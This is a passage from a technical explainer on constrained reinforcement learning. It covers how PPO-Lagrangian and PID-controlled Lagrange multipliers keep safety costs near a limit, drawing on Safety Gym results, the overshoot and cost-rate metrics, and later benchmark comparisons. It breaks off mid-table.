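3. It computes a reward advantage $A_r$ and a cost advantage $A_c$ for each step, with the help of a reward critic and a separate cost critic.
4. It combines the two into a single advantage:

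$$A = \frac{A_r - \lambda A_c}{1 + \lambda}.$$

5. It takes several clipped PPO steps on this combined advantage and then trains both critics on the same batch.

The two-route robot can illustrate the numbers. It reaches 10 goals at a cost of 50 if it goes through the hazard, and 6 goals at no cost if it goes around. Suppose it goes through with probability 0.8 and does so in 24 of the 30 episodes in its batch. The average cost is then 40, which is 15 over the limit. If the multiplier was 0.05 and the step size is 0.004, the new multiplier is

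$$\lambda = 0.05 + 0.004 \times (40 - 25) = 0.11.$$

On average, the current policy reaches 9.2 goals at a cost of 40. The advantages of each route are relative to these averages:

| Route | Reward advantage | Cost advantage | Combined, λ = 0.05 | Combined, λ = 0.11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through the hazard | +0.8 | +10 | +0.29 | −0.27 |
| Around the hazard | −3.2 | −40 | −1.14 | +1.08 |

With the new multiplier, the update pushes the policy towards the safe route, whereas the old one would have made the robot go through the hazard even more often.

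But one update isn't enough to bring the cost back to the limit. With a clipping range of 0.2, the PPO objective stops rising once the probability of going through has fallen from 0.8 to 0.64. The expected cost is then 32, still 7 over the limit, so the multiplier will probably rise again after the next batch.

OmniSafe's documentation says the multiplier is updated after the policy, but OmniSafe's code updates the multiplier first. In the example, updating the policy first would have given the robot's policy one more update in the wrong direction.

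### Why the advantage is divided by 1 + λ

For a fixed multiplier, dividing by $1+\lambda$ scales the whole objective by a positive number, so it changes the size of the gradient but not which policy is best. Without the division, the cost term would be nine times as large with a multiplier of 9 as with a multiplier of 1, and a learning rate that works early in training could be far too high later. The division gives reward a weight of $1/(1+\lambda)$ and cost a weight of $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$, which always add up to 1. *Lagrangian Methods*, from the documentation of another library, Safe Policy Optimization, includes the same division.

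The division also limits how strongly the agent can react to a very high multiplier. When $\lambda$ rises from 1 to 9, the weight on cost increases from 0.5 to 0.9. A further rise to 99 only increases it to 0.99. This further rise mainly reduces the weight on reward, from 0.1 to 0.01, so the agent learns hardly anything about its task.

The multiplier depends on the undiscounted sum of costs over all 1,000 steps, but the advantages in the policy gradient usually discount future costs. Safe Policy Optimization lists a discount factor of 0.99, which means a collision 100 steps ahead counts for 37% of its cost and one 500 steps ahead for less than 1%. The agent may therefore do little to avoid distant collisions even when the multiplier is high.

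OmniSafe can also standardise the reward advantages and the cost advantages before combining them. This makes tuning easier when rewards and costs have very different scales, but it also means the multiplier no longer measures how much reward a unit of cost is worth, as it did for the two-route robot.

SourcePulse's *safety-starter-agents* summarises the code that OpenAI released for its experiments. This version of PPO doesn't normalise observations or rewards. It includes early stopping, which cuts short the passes over a batch, typically because the policy has already changed too much. The code was meant to make the algorithms easy to compare, not to get the best performance from any of them.

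### The 2019 experiments

Ray and colleagues compared five algorithms. PPO and TRPO ignore cost, PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian add an adaptive multiplier, and CPO computes its multiplier from scratch at each update. All five used networks with two hidden layers of 256 units, and the researchers ran every combination of algorithm and environment with three random seeds.

| | Point and Car | Doggo |
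|---|---|---|
| Training steps | 10 million | 100 million |
| Training episodes | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Steps per batch | 30,000 | 60,000 |
| Episodes per batch | 30 | 60 |
| Updates in a run | about 333 | about 1,667 |

A batch of 30 episodes gives only a rough estimate of the expected cost. If the two-route robot already followed its best policy, the coin flip, each episode would cost either 0 or 50, and the batch average would have a standard error of about 4.6. With the step size of 0.004, this noise alone would typically move the multiplier by about 0.018 per update, more than a fifth of its correct value of 0.08. A smaller step size would reduce the noise in the multiplier, but the multiplier would rise more slowly when the agent is over the limit.

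The researchers tuned the settings by hand for each class of algorithm and warned that the results don't represent the best each could do. Tuning matters for Lagrangian methods because, according to OmniSafe's documentation, the agent may earn little reward if the initial multiplier or its learning rate is too high, and may violate the constraint if they are too low.

To average over environments of different difficulty, Ray and colleagues divided each result by the corresponding result of unconstrained PPO:

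$$\text{return} = \frac{J_r}{J_r^{\text{PPO}}}, \qquad \text{violation} = \frac{\max(0,\; J_c - d)}{J_c^{\text{PPO}} - d}, \qquad \text{cost rate} = \frac{\rho_c}{\rho_c^{\text{PPO}}}.$$

Return and violation refer to the end of training. The cost rate $\rho_c$ is the sum of all costs during training divided by the number of steps. These are the averages over all 18 environments:

| Measure | PPO | TRPO | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian | TRPO-Lagrangian |
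|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return | 1.0 | 1.094 | 0.784 | 0.24 | 0.331 |
| Violation | 1.0 | 1.132 | 0.593 | 0.026 | 0.018 |
| Cost rate | 1.0 | 1.004 | 0.646 | 0.245 | 0.265 |

PPO-Lagrangian ended training close to the limit. If unconstrained PPO had a final cost of 65 in some environment, which is 40 over the limit of 25, a violation score of 0.026 would mean that PPO-Lagrangian exceeded the limit by about 1. Part of this excess may be noise, because the formula sets every negative excess to zero, and so even an agent with an expected cost of exactly 25 gets a positive score on average.

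Ray and colleagues rank any agent that violates the constraint below every agent that satisfies it, so CPO's return of 0.784 doesn't make up for its violation of 0.593. If two agents both satisfy the constraint, one is better only if it does better on return or cost rate and no worse on the other. On the 18-environment average, PPO-Lagrangian has the lower cost rate and TRPO-Lagrangian has the higher return, so neither beats the other.

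### How much reward the constraint costs

PPO-Lagrangian's low return of 0.24 is measured against an agent that ignores the limit. The tabular theory instead measures regret against the best policy within the limit, and nobody knows what return that policy would get in Safety Gym. We therefore can't tell from the score how much of the reward had to be lost to stay within the limit.

Results for the separate groups of environments give some clues:

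| Environments | Return: PPO-Lagrangian | Return: TRPO-Lagrangian | Return: CPO | Violation: PPO-Lagrangian | Violation: TRPO-Lagrangian | Violation: CPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point | 0.348 | 0.565 | 1.005 | 0.054 | 0.014 | 0.353 |
| Car | 0.373 | 0.374 | 0.794 | 0.004 | 0.022 | 0.361 |
| Doggo | 0.0 | 0.054 | 0.552 | 0.021 | 0.019 | 1.065 |
| Level 1 | 0.354 | 0.509 | 0.946 | 0.034 | 0.024 | 0.757 |
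| Level 2 | 0.126 | 0.153 | 0.621 | 0.019 | 0.013 | 0.428 |

With the Point robot, TRPO-Lagrangian earned a much higher return than PPO-Lagrangian, with a smaller violation and almost the same cost rate (0.274 and 0.278). So PPO-Lagrangian could have earned more reward without being less safe. The multiplier may not have caused this gap, since unconstrained TRPO also outscored unconstrained PPO on these tasks, by 1.436 to 1. Each Lagrangian agent earned between 35% and 40% of its unconstrained counterpart's return.

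PPO-Lagrangian did worst with the Doggo robot, where its average return was 0.0 even though it trained for ten times as many steps as with the other robots. Unconstrained PPO learned to walk and earned high returns, and PPO-Lagrangian could handle the obstacles when the robot was easy to drive. The agents failed when they had to learn walking and safety together. Without the six Doggo environments, PPO-Lagrangian's average return would be 0.36 instead of 0.24.

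Ray and colleagues leave the cause open and call for further research. One plausible explanation is that the penalty discourages movement too early. A robot that barely moves rarely hits anything, while one that stumbles as it learns to walk will hit obstacles before it earns much reward. The 2017 experiment with the four-legged ant is consistent with this explanation, since a fixed penalty of 5 kept the ant from learning to earn any reward.

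For researchers with less computing power, Ray and colleagues recommend a smaller set of six environments. Four use Point, one uses Car and one uses Doggo, and only one of the six is at level 2. PPO-Lagrangian's return on this set is 0.38, over 50% higher than on all 18, so scores from the small set can't be compared with scores from the full one.

### CPO and the contradiction with 2017

CPO's violations were worst on the Doggo tasks, where its score of 1.065 was higher than that of PPO, which had no information about cost. CPO still responded to cost there, since TRPO, the unconstrained algorithm it extends, scored 1.513.

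Ray and colleagues attribute CPO's failure to approximation errors and harder environments, as Achiam later did in his thesis. But the Lagrangian agents mostly satisfied the constraint even though they also rely on approximations. In its blog post, OpenAI called this surprising and said it overturned a previous result in the field. Achiam, who invented CPO, helped correct the earlier result as an author of the Safety Gym paper.

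The most informative comparison is between CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian, because both restrict each update to a trust region and they differ mainly in how they set the multiplier. CPO and its main baseline in 2017 also differed mainly in this way. On Safety Gym, TRPO-Lagrangian had a violation of 0.018 and CPO had one of 0.593. The choice of three random seeds is unlikely to explain a gap this large, although better tuning might have narrowed it.

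The 2017 and 2019 results only partly conflict. The Lagrangian baseline of 2017 also usually ended training within the limit, and its weakness was that it exceeded the limit earlier in training. The results differ on CPO, which no longer stayed near the limit in 2019. Its cost rate over the whole of training was also higher, at 0.646 compared with 0.265 for TRPO-Lagrangian.

CPO's violation score falls from 0.757 at level 1 to 0.428 at level 2, but this doesn't mean CPO was safer in the more crowded environments. The score is relative to PPO, which incurs much higher costs at level 2, so the same excess over the limit gives a lower score.

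### Overshoot during training

The violation score covers only the end of training, so an agent can exceed the limit for a long time before then and still get a perfect score. Ray and colleagues therefore also published learning curves for every environment, which show the average cost per episode with a dashed line at the limit. Overshoot appears in these curves as a stretch above the line before the multiplier brings the cost back down.

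In his thesis, Achiam writes that the intermediate policies of Lagrangian agents often violate the constraint. He reports many problematic cases of overshoot and oscillation in his experiments with colleagues, and he considers both inherent in how the multiplier learns. OmniSafe's documentation also lists overshoot as a known problem with the method.

All five algorithms learn about danger only from their own experience, so some harm during training is unavoidable. They also discard each batch of experience after using it. Ray and colleagues point out that such agents must keep having unsafe contacts to keep learning about danger. They suggest that agents with a memory of past experience, or a learned model of their surroundings, might need fewer.

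An invented training run with 10,000 episodes shows how much overshoot the reported scores can miss. Suppose an agent has an average cost of 100 in its first 2,000 episodes, until the multiplier is high enough. The multiplier then stays too high, and the agent has an average cost of 6.25 in the remaining 8,000. It ends well within the limit, so its violation score is 0. Its average cost over the whole run is

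$$0.2 \times 100 + 0.8 \times 6.25 = 25,$$

exactly the limit. Yet the agent exceeded the limit by 75 per episode for a fifth of its training, a positive-part violation of 150,000.

### The case for cost rate

Some earlier papers judged safety during training by eye, preferring the algorithm whose learning curves had fewer or smaller spikes. Others counted how often the agent entered an unsafe state. Ray and colleagues wanted a number that includes everything the agent does in training, rather than its behaviour in separate test episodes.

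"Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning" acknowledges that cost rate is a debatable choice and gives several reasons for it. A lower cost rate means fewer unsafe events per step. Unlike total cost, it allows comparisons between runs of different lengths, though a bad start affects the average less in a much longer run. Cost rate also includes costs below the limit, which the paper considers right because equal sums of cost usually carry equal risk. For example, an agent's fiftieth collision in an episode does the same damage as its fifth.

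Finally, cost rate leads to a simple test for a safe training run. If $T$ is the length of an episode, the average episode respected the limit when

$$\rho_c\, T \le d.$$

With 1,000 steps per episode and a limit of 25, the cost rate may be at most 0.025. The published plots of cost rate include a dashed line at this value.

Ray and colleagues concede that a run in which the cost swings widely can have the same cost rate as one in which it stays constant, although the steady run is clearly preferable. They still judge cost rate to be a good measure on balance.

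The weakness follows from what the test measures. Let $C_k$ be the cost in episode $k$ of a run with $K$ episodes. The cost rate is the sum of all $C_k$ divided by $KT$ steps, so

$$\rho_c\, T \le d \quad \Longleftrightarrow \quad \sum_{k=1}^{K} (C_k - d) \le 0.$$

The right-hand side is the signed violation, computed from the costs the agent incurred instead of expected costs. A training run passes the test exactly when its signed violation is zero or negative.

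The robot that alternated between an overly safe and an unsafe policy for six episodes passes, despite a positive-part violation of 75. Its total cost of 150 over 6,000 steps gives a cost rate of exactly 0.025.

Ray and colleagues' choice of cost rate is hard to reconcile with another of their arguments. They write that they prefer constraints to a general trade-off between several objectives because a safety requirement usually has a saturation point. Once the system meets the requirement, lowering the cost further doesn't make it meaningfully safer. If so, an episode with a cost of 0 is hardly better than one with a cost of 25 and can't make up for one with a cost of 50. But cost rate gives full credit for the reduction from 25 to 0. The two are consistent only if the limit is a budget for a whole training run, as it might be for wear on a machine, and not a requirement for each policy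 the agent uses.

Positive-part violation would avoid the offsetting, but it is harder to measure because it requires each policy's expected cost, and a batch gives only an estimate. If a two-route robot follows the coin-flip policy for all 10,000 episodes, its expected cost never exceeds the limit, so its true positive-part violation is zero. But the average cost would be above 25 by chance in about half of its batches. With a standard error of 4.6, the measured excess would average about 1.8 per episode and add up to roughly 18,000 over the run. In a signed sum, the same errors would largely cancel. The false excess is still small next to the 150,000 in the overshoot example, so the batch averages in an ordinary training log are accurate enough to reveal a large overshoot.

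The normalised cost rates in the results can't replace this test. PPO-Lagrangian's average of 0.245 would correspond to a cost rate of at most 0.025 only in an environment where unconstrained PPO's is about 0.1 or less. In the published plots, the cost-rate scales range from 0.06 or 0.07 in the easier environments to 0.30 in several button tasks. An average over such different environments doesn't show how many individual runs passed.

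## PID-controlled multipliers, 2020

PPO-Lagrangian's overshoot is a familiar problem in control engineering. If a heater's power depends only on how cold a room has been so far, it keeps heating after the room is warm, and the temperature swings around its target. In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) showed that the usual multiplier works the same way, because it responds only to accumulated error. This is the integral term in proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control. They added the other two terms, which engineers commonly use to reduce such swings. The proportional term responds to the current error, and the derivative term responds to the error's rate of change.

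### Why cost and multiplier swing out of step

In control terms, the cost limit is the target, the measured cost is the reading and the multiplier is the dial. If the multiplier starts at zero and never returns to its floor, the usual updates add up to

$$\lambda_k = K_I \sum_{j=1}^{k} \bigl(J_c(\pi_j) - d\bigr),$$

where $K_I$ is the multiplier's step size. The multiplier is the accumulated excess times a constant, which is the definition of integral control.

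A multiplier proportional to the accumulated excess grows as long as the cost is above the limit, so it peaks only when the cost has fallen back to the limit, as in the two-route robot's cycle. If the excess follows a wave $E\cos\omega k$, the multiplier follows $(K_I E/\omega)\sin\omega k$ around its average, lagging the excess by a quarter of a cycle. Stooke and colleagues show a run on Safety Gym's DoggoButton1 task in which cost and multiplier oscillate throughout training with this 90-degree lag.

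The floor at zero prevents a further delay. Centorrino, Hoteit and colleagues (2026), in *SPPID*, describe integrator windup, in which the accumulated sum falls without bound while the constraint is inactive. Suppose the cost stays 20 below the limit for 100 updates. Without a floor, the sum would reach −2,000, and the cost would have to stay 20 above the limit for another 100 updates before any penalty applied. With the floor, the penalty starts at the first update above the limit.

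### A mass on a spring

The equations behind the swings are older than deep reinforcement learning. In 1988, Platt and Barr, in *Constrained Differential Optimization*, studied a neural system that minimises a function $f$ subject to $g = 0$. In the notation of constrained reinforcement learning, $f$ is the negative of the expected reward, $g = J_c - d$ is the excess over the limit, and $\theta$ stands for the weights. A dot marks a rate of change over training:

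$$\dot\theta = -\nabla f - \lambda \nabla g, \qquad \dot\lambda = K_I\, g.$$

Differentiating the first equation and inserting the second gives

$$\ddot\theta + A\,\dot\theta + K_I\, g\,\nabla g = 0, \qquad A = \nabla^2 f + \lambda \nabla^2 g.$$

This is the equation of a mass on a spring with friction. The first term is the acceleration of the weights, and the last is a spring force that pulls the cost back to the limit, with stiffness set by $K_I$. The damping matrix $A$ acts as friction and consists of the curvature of the reward and the cost.

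Platt and Barr proved convergence with an energy argument. The total energy is the sum of the motion of the weights and the tension of the spring:

$$E = \tfrac12 \|\dot\theta\|^2 + \tfrac12 K_I\, g^2, \qquad \dot E = -\,\dot\theta^\top A\, \dot\theta.$$

If $A$ is positive definite, the energy falls whenever the weights move. If the weights and the multiplier also stay bounded, the system comes to rest with the constraint satisfied.

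Without friction, the energy never falls. Platt and Barr saw this when they tried to recover a clean code from a noisy signal. Their objective was linear, and the basic method oscillated without damping. The two-route robot has the same problem because its reward and cost are both linear in the probability of driving through the hazard.

The energy also explains why a higher $K_I$ makes the swings smaller. If friction is negligible and a single weight is moving at speed $v$ when the cost crosses the limit, the spring stops it at an excess of $v/\sqrt{K_I}$. Raising $K_I$ 100-fold therefore cuts both the size and the period of the swings to a tenth. A larger step size did not shrink the swings in the tabular experiments, but there it applied to the policy as well as the multiplier.

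Whether the system swings at all depends on the ratio of the two step sizes. For a single weight, Baelde (2026), in *Parametric Resonance in Primal-Dual Learning for Slowly Non-Stationary Constrained MDPs*, gives the condition

$$\frac{\text{multiplier step size}}{\text{policy step size}} > \frac{a^2}{4c^2},$$

where $a$ is the curvature of the reward and $c$ is the change in cost per unit of weight. If both are 1, the system swings as soon as the multiplier's step size is more than a quarter of the policy's. In the default settings of three public code libraries, Baelde found ratios of 117 to 167. At a ratio of 100, with $a = c = 1$, each peak would still be about 73% as high as the previous one.

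### The term that proportional control adds

Stooke and colleagues add a multiple of the current excess to the multiplier:

$$\lambda = K_P\, g + K_I \int g \,dt, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \dot\lambda = K_P\, \dot g + K_I\, g.$$

Since $\dot g = \nabla g^\top \dot\theta$, the same substitution as before leads to

$$\ddot\theta + \bigl(A + K_P\, \nabla g\, \nabla g^\top\bigr)\dot\theta + K_I\, g\, \nabla g = 0.$$

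The new term in the damping matrix is the outer product of a vector with itself, so it is positive semidefinite. It removes energy at an additional rate of $K_P\,\dot g^2$, whether the cost is rising or falling. It only damps movement along the gradient of the cost, so the system may still fail to settle if the curvature $A$ is negative in other directions.

For the two-route robot, with both step sizes at 0.0005, a proportional gain of 0.01 halves the size of the swings about every 440 episodes. With a gain of 0.08, the cost returns to the limit without overshooting. Tabular regularisation also damps the swings, but it leaves the cost slightly above the limit. Proportional control does not move the resting point, because the proportional term is zero at the limit, where $g = 0$.

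The integral term is still necessary, because the proportional term is positive only when the cost exceeds the limit. With a proportional gain of 0.01 and no integral term, the robot's cost would have to stay 8 above the limit to keep the multiplier at 0.08, so it would settle at 33 instead of 25.

An older way to add damping is to add a quadratic penalty $\tfrac{c}{2}g^2$ to the Lagrangian. Its damping matrix is

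$$A + c\,\nabla g\,\nabla g^\top + c\, g\, \nabla^2 g.$$

Stooke and colleagues count the last term as a disadvantage of the penalty method because it may be negative, but their own damping matrix contains the same term within $A = \nabla^2 f + \lambda\nabla^2 g$, where $\lambda$ now includes $K_P\,g$. When $c = K_P$, the two methods exert the same force on the weights. Centorrino and colleagues also find that proportional control amounts to using the augmented Lagrangian, which includes this penalty. In practice, proportional control has the advantage of changing only the multiplier update, so the policy-learning code can stay as it is.

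### What derivative control does

The derivative term adds $K_D\,\dot g$ to the multiplier, so the penalty rises while the cost is still rising towards the limit. The dynamics of integral and derivative control together are

$$B\,\ddot\theta + A\,\dot\theta + \bigl(K_I\, g + K_D\, \dot\theta^\top \nabla^2 g\, \dot\theta\bigr)\nabla g = 0, \qquad B = \mathrm{Id} + K_D\, \nabla g\, \nabla g^\top,$$

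where $\mathrm{Id}$ is the identity matrix. The matrix $B$ acts like extra mass in the direction that changes the cost. If the cost is linear in the weights, the term with $\nabla^2 g$ is zero and only this extra mass remains.

Let $m = 1 + K_D \|\nabla g\|^2$. The derivative term slows the cost's rise by a factor of $m$, which gives the integral term more time to respond. With negligible friction, the first overshoot shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt m$. For $m = 4$, the cost rises at a quarter of the speed and overshoots half as far. But the extra mass makes friction less effective, so later swings take longer to die down.

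When the cost is not linear, the curvature term adjusts the multiplier in anticipation of changes in the cost. Stooke and colleagues warn that derivative control may be prone to instability. In their algorithm, the derivative term responds only to rising costs, so it never slows the cost's return to the limit.

### The algorithm line by line

The designer chooses three gains, $K_P$, $K_I$ and $K_D$, none of them negative. The accumulated excess $I$ and the previous cost $J_{\text{prev}}$ both start at zero. After each batch of experience, the algorithm takes the average episode cost $J_C$ and computes:

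1. $\Delta \leftarrow J_C - d$, the current excess over the limit.
2. $\partial \leftarrow \max(0,\; J_C - J_{\text{prev}})$, the rise in cost since the last update.
3. $I \leftarrow \max(0,\; I + \Delta)$, the accumulated excess.
4. $\lambda \leftarrow \max(0,\; K_P\,\Delta + K_I\, I + K_D\,\partial)$, the new multiplier.
5. $J_{\text{prev}} \leftarrow J_C$, for use in the next update.

The agent then updates its policy with this multiplier, as in PPO-Lagrangian. Setting $K_P$ and $K_D$ to zero gives the usual multiplier.

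The following example compares the two on a fixed sequence of costs, with a limit of 25 and gains of $K_P = 0.02$, $K_I = 0.01$ and $K_D = 0.01$:

| Update | Cost | Excess $\Delta$ | $K_P\,\Delta$ | $K_D\,\partial$ | λ, integral only ($K_I\, I$) | λ, PID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | −5 | −0.10 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 40 | 15 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 60 | 35 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 1.40 |
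| 4 | 45 | 20 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.70 | 1.10 |
| 5 | 30 | 5 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| 6 | 22 | −3 | −0.06 | 0 | 0.72 | 0.66 |

The cost and the PID multiplier both peak at update 3. The integral multiplier peaks at update 5, when the cost has almost returned to the limit. At update 3, the cost gradient's weight in the policy update, $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$, is 58% under PID and 33% under integral control. At update 6, when the agent is back within the limit, the PID multiplier is lower than the integral multiplier.

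In training, the higher PID multipliers at updates 2 and 3 would reduce later costs, so the two agents' cost sequences would soon differ. The fixed sequence shows only the difference in timing.

The first PID value, 0.10, is a side effect of starting the previous cost at zero. The algorithm treats the first cost of 20 as a rise of 20 and applies a penalty even though the agent is within the limit.

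At update 4, the PID multiplier falls although the cost is still 20 over the limit. *On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization* (Sohrabi, Ramirez et al., 2024) derives when this happens under proportional-integral (PI) control. The multiplier falls if the excess drops below $K_P/(K_P + K_I)$ of its previous value. In the example, this fraction is two thirds, so the threshold is about 23, and the excess falls from 35 to 20. Such a large improvement suggests that the penalty is already high enough, and raising it further would risk pushing the cost too far below the limit.

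Sohrabi and colleagues also explain why momentum, a standard way to speed up gradient methods, makes the swings worse. They prove that momentum is equivalent to PI control with a negative proportional gain, applied to a smoothed error. With a step size $\alpha$ and the common momentum value of 0.9, the integral gain is $10\alpha$ and the proportional gain is $-90\alpha$. The negative proportional gain makes the multiplier rise fastest while the violation is shrinking.

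### Smoothing in practice

A batch gives a noisy estimate of the expected cost, and the proportional and derivative terms pass this noise on to the multiplier, so Stooke and colleagues smooth both. At each update, the proportional term keeps 95% of its old value and takes 5% from the new excess, so it averages over roughly the last 20 updates. The derivative term compares the smoothed cost with its value 15 updates earlier.

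This smoothing also slows the controller. In the six-update example, it would cut the largest proportional contribution from 0.70 to about 0.06, and the multiplier would again peak at update 5. Smoothed PID control can damp only swings that last much longer than 20 updates, so the rows of the example are best read as snapshots many updates apart.

OmniSafe's version includes the same smoothing and adds an optional cap on the multiplier. Its code recomputes the multiplier from the three PID terms at each update, as the original algorithm does. Its documentation instead gives a formula that adds all three terms to the previous multiplier, which would make the proportional term accumulate and act as integral control.

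### The Safety Gym experiments

Stooke and colleagues built their controller into PPO and compared it with the same agent under integral control alone. The policy network included an LSTM, a layer that carries information from earlier steps, so the agent could use what it had seen earlier in the episode. Each update used 13,312 steps, or about 13 episodes' worth, compared with 30 or 60 episodes in the 2019 experiments. The main comparisons covered four tasks:

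| Environment | Cost limit | Steps with unsafe contact allowed, on average |
|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 25 | 2.5% |
| CarButton1 | 50 | 5% |
| DoggoGoal2 | 50 | 5% |
| DoggoButton1 | 200 | 20% |

With integral control, the cost oscillated or overshot and took a long time to settle in most of the Safety Gym environments. On DoggoButton1, the researchers also tried cost limits of 50, 100 and 150. At an integral gain of 0.01, cost and return both oscillated without proportional control. Adding a proportional gain of 1 damped the oscillations at all four limits and kept returns good.

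They then varied $K_I$ over a wide range on DoggoGoal2, with four runs per setting. Under integral control alone, a higher $K_I$ reduced both the period and the size of the swings until they disappeared, as the spring equation predicts, but the highest values also reduced the return. With a proportional gain of 0.25 or 1, most oscillations were no larger than the noise for any $K_I$ above 0.0001, and returns stayed relatively high for $K_I$ below 0.1. The usable range of $K_I$ therefore covered about three orders of magnitude.

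The lower returns at a high $K_I$ seem to come from swings in the multiplier. On DoggoButton1, an integral gain of 0.1 removed the cost oscillations, but in the first 500 updates the multiplier jumped between very low values, where the agent learns almost only from reward, and very high values, where it learns almost only from cost. With $K_I = 0.001$ and proportional control, the multiplier was much steadier, so the agent could keep improving its reward at every update.

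To compare safety over whole training runs, the researchers used a "figure of merit" that sums, over all updates, the amount by which cost exceeds the limit. They estimated it from the costs in the training batches, so noise inflates it, more than it would with the larger batches used for Safety Gym in 2019. Safety Gym's cost rate, by contrast, is a signed measure.

On DoggoGoal2, Stooke and colleagues plotted the final return against this violation, with one point for each setting of $K_I$. Some PI-controlled agents achieved combinations of high return and low violation that integral control didn't reach at any $K_I$. A badly chosen $K_I$ for the baseline can't explain this result, so it is stronger evidence than a comparison at a single setting. In all four environments, PI control reduced the violation for values of $K_I$ below 0.1. Above that, the integral term dominated and the proportional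 term made little difference. The paper presents these comparisons as plots, without a table of scores.

Sohrabi and colleagues found a similar effect outside reinforcement learning. They trained image classifiers with at most 30% of the connections in each layer allowed to be active. With integral control, the layers ended between 5 and 28 percentage points below the limit, which wasted capacity. With PI control, every layer ended between 1.7 points below the limit and 0.1 points above it, and test accuracy rose from 84.1% to 86.2%.

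Derivative control removed the remaining overshoot on DoggoButton1, with and without the proportional term. It also slowed the rise of the cost towards the limit, which would give a human supervisor more time to react. In another test, the researchers raised the limit during training, from 10 to 35 on PointGoal1 and from 50 to 100 on CarButton1. Derivative control made the cost rise more gradually to the new limit, as the extra mass in the equation predicts, and reduced the overshoot.

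### Making the gains independent of the reward scale

Suppose the designer of the two-route robot awards 10 points per goal instead of 1. The best policy is still the coin flip, but the correct multiplier rises from 0.08 to 0.8. With the same $K_I$, the robot has to accumulate ten times as much excess cost before the multiplier is high enough. To get the same learning behaviour, the designer would have to multiply all three gains and the initial multiplier by 10. The balance between reward and cost can also change during a single run as the agent improves.

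Stooke and colleagues remove this dependence by rescaling the cost gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta L = \frac{1}{1+\lambda}\,\nabla_\theta J_r - \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}\,\beta\,\nabla_\theta J_c, \qquad \beta = \frac{\|\nabla_\theta J_r\|}{\|\nabla_\theta J_c\|}.$$

Each unit of cost is now weighted by $\lambda\beta$ instead of $\lambda$, so reward and cost contribute gradients of equal length at $\lambda = 1$. For the robot, the reward changes by 4 and the cost by 50 when the probability of going through rises from 0 to 1, so $\beta = 4/50 = 0.08$. If each goal is worth 10 points, $\beta$ is 0.8. The correct multiplier is 1 in both cases, which makes 1 a natural starting value.

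To test the rescaling, they trained agents on PointGoal1 with rewards multiplied by 0.1, 1 and 10, using $K_I = 0.001$ and $K_P = 0.1$. Without rescaling, the three agents learned very differently, and with the largest rewards the multiplier had not settled by the end of training. With rescaling, the agents' costs and returns were almost identical throughout training. Integral control gave similar results on PointGoal1 and DoggoGoal2.

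They also tried an alternative $\beta$ that compares how far a reward-only update and a cost-only update would each change the policy, measured by KL divergence. This also worked, but less uniformly. The main experiments on oscillation used neither form of rescaling.

### Open questions about tuning, comparison and convergence

Stooke and colleagues set the gains by hand, which they present as evidence that tuning is easy, but *LOCU* (2026) reports that choosing the three gains remains a practical bottleneck. In its test with several constraints, only a narrow range around $K_I = 0.001$ kept the costs fairly steady near their limits. In Sohrabi and colleagues' classifiers, raising $K_P$ reduced the overshoot at first, but raising it further eventually left the constraint unsatisfied. They suggest starting with a large $K_P$ and then trying several values of $K_I$.

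The 2020 paper claims a new state of the art over the 2019 Safety Gym results, but the scores aren't directly comparable. Three of its four main tasks had a looser limit than the 25 used in 2019, although unconstrained PPO still far exceeded every limit. The recurrent policy, larger network and normalised observations may also have helped. PPO-Lagrangian earned no return on the Doggo tasks in 2019, but in 2020 even agents with integral control alone learned to earn reward there, so PID control can't be the only reason for the improvement. The comparison between controllers within the 2020 experiments doesn't have this problem.

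In an independent comparison, *Saute RL* (2022), which proposes a competing method, reports no significant difference between PID-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian even after considerable tuning. In its Car Goal task, the average cost during training was 13.7 with PID and 16.7 without, but the worst 1% of episodes had costs above 83 with PID and above 64 without. These figures pool the costs from training, so they don't show whether PID reduced swings in cost over time.

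Baelde tested PID control with a different algorithm, soft actor-critic, in an environment where the policy's effect on cost varied periodically. At one strength of this variation, the plain multiplier oscillated persistently in 29 of 50 runs, and the PID multiplier in 2 of 50. Linear theory had implied that PID would not stop the oscillation under these conditions, and Baelde attributes most of the improvement to the multiplier's floor at zero. Most of the drop in return remained with PID.

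The damping equations also assume exact gradients, continuous time and a constraint that holds with equality. Stooke and colleagues left a rigorous analysis to future work. Earlier convergence proofs for multiplier methods with neural networks relied on the multiplier changing more slowly than the policy, but PID control is designed to make the multiplier respond faster. Several later papers, including *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026), replace PID with another controller.

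Centorrino and colleagues, who call the 2020 rule heuristic, proved convergence for a related family of controllers. Their results cover convex problems and, for equality constraints, points near a solution. Neither result generally applies to a neural policy with a cost limit, because the policy's reward and cost are generally not convex in its weights and the limit is an inequality. Their controller for inequalities also has no derivative term, so the proofs don't cover the full PID rule even for convex problems.

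## Overshoot measured again on newer benchmarks, 2023 to 2026

No convergence proof covers PID control of a neural agent, so only experiments can show how much overshoot it prevents. Since 2023, several groups have compared PPO-Lagrangian with PPO-PID (PPO with a PID-controlled multiplier) on more tasks, and often with more random seeds, than the papers of 2019 and 2020. Most of their tables list the cost at the end of training. Like Safety Gym's violation score, this number leaves out everything the agent did before then, so the experiments provide much less evidence about overshoot than their number suggests.

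### Final costs on Safety-Gymnasium

Safety-Gymnasium is the 2023 successor to Safety Gym. It has navigation tasks like those in the 2019 original, as well as velocity tasks, in which a simulated body runs forwards and incurs a cost for every step above a speed limit. *On-Policy Algorithms*, a page in the documentation for the OmniSafe code library, lists final scores for 14 tasks. Every agent trained for 10 million steps with the library's default settings and a cost limit of 25.

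On the six velocity tasks, CPO and PPO-PID ended within the limit every time. PPO-Lagrangian did so on five and had a cost of 28 on the sixth. Unconstrained PPO had costs between 165 and 960. The eight navigation tasks were much harder:

| Task and level | Reward: PPO | Reward: PPO-Lagrangian | Reward: CPO | Reward: PPO-PID | Cost: PPO-Lagrangian | Cost: CPO | Cost: PPO-PID |
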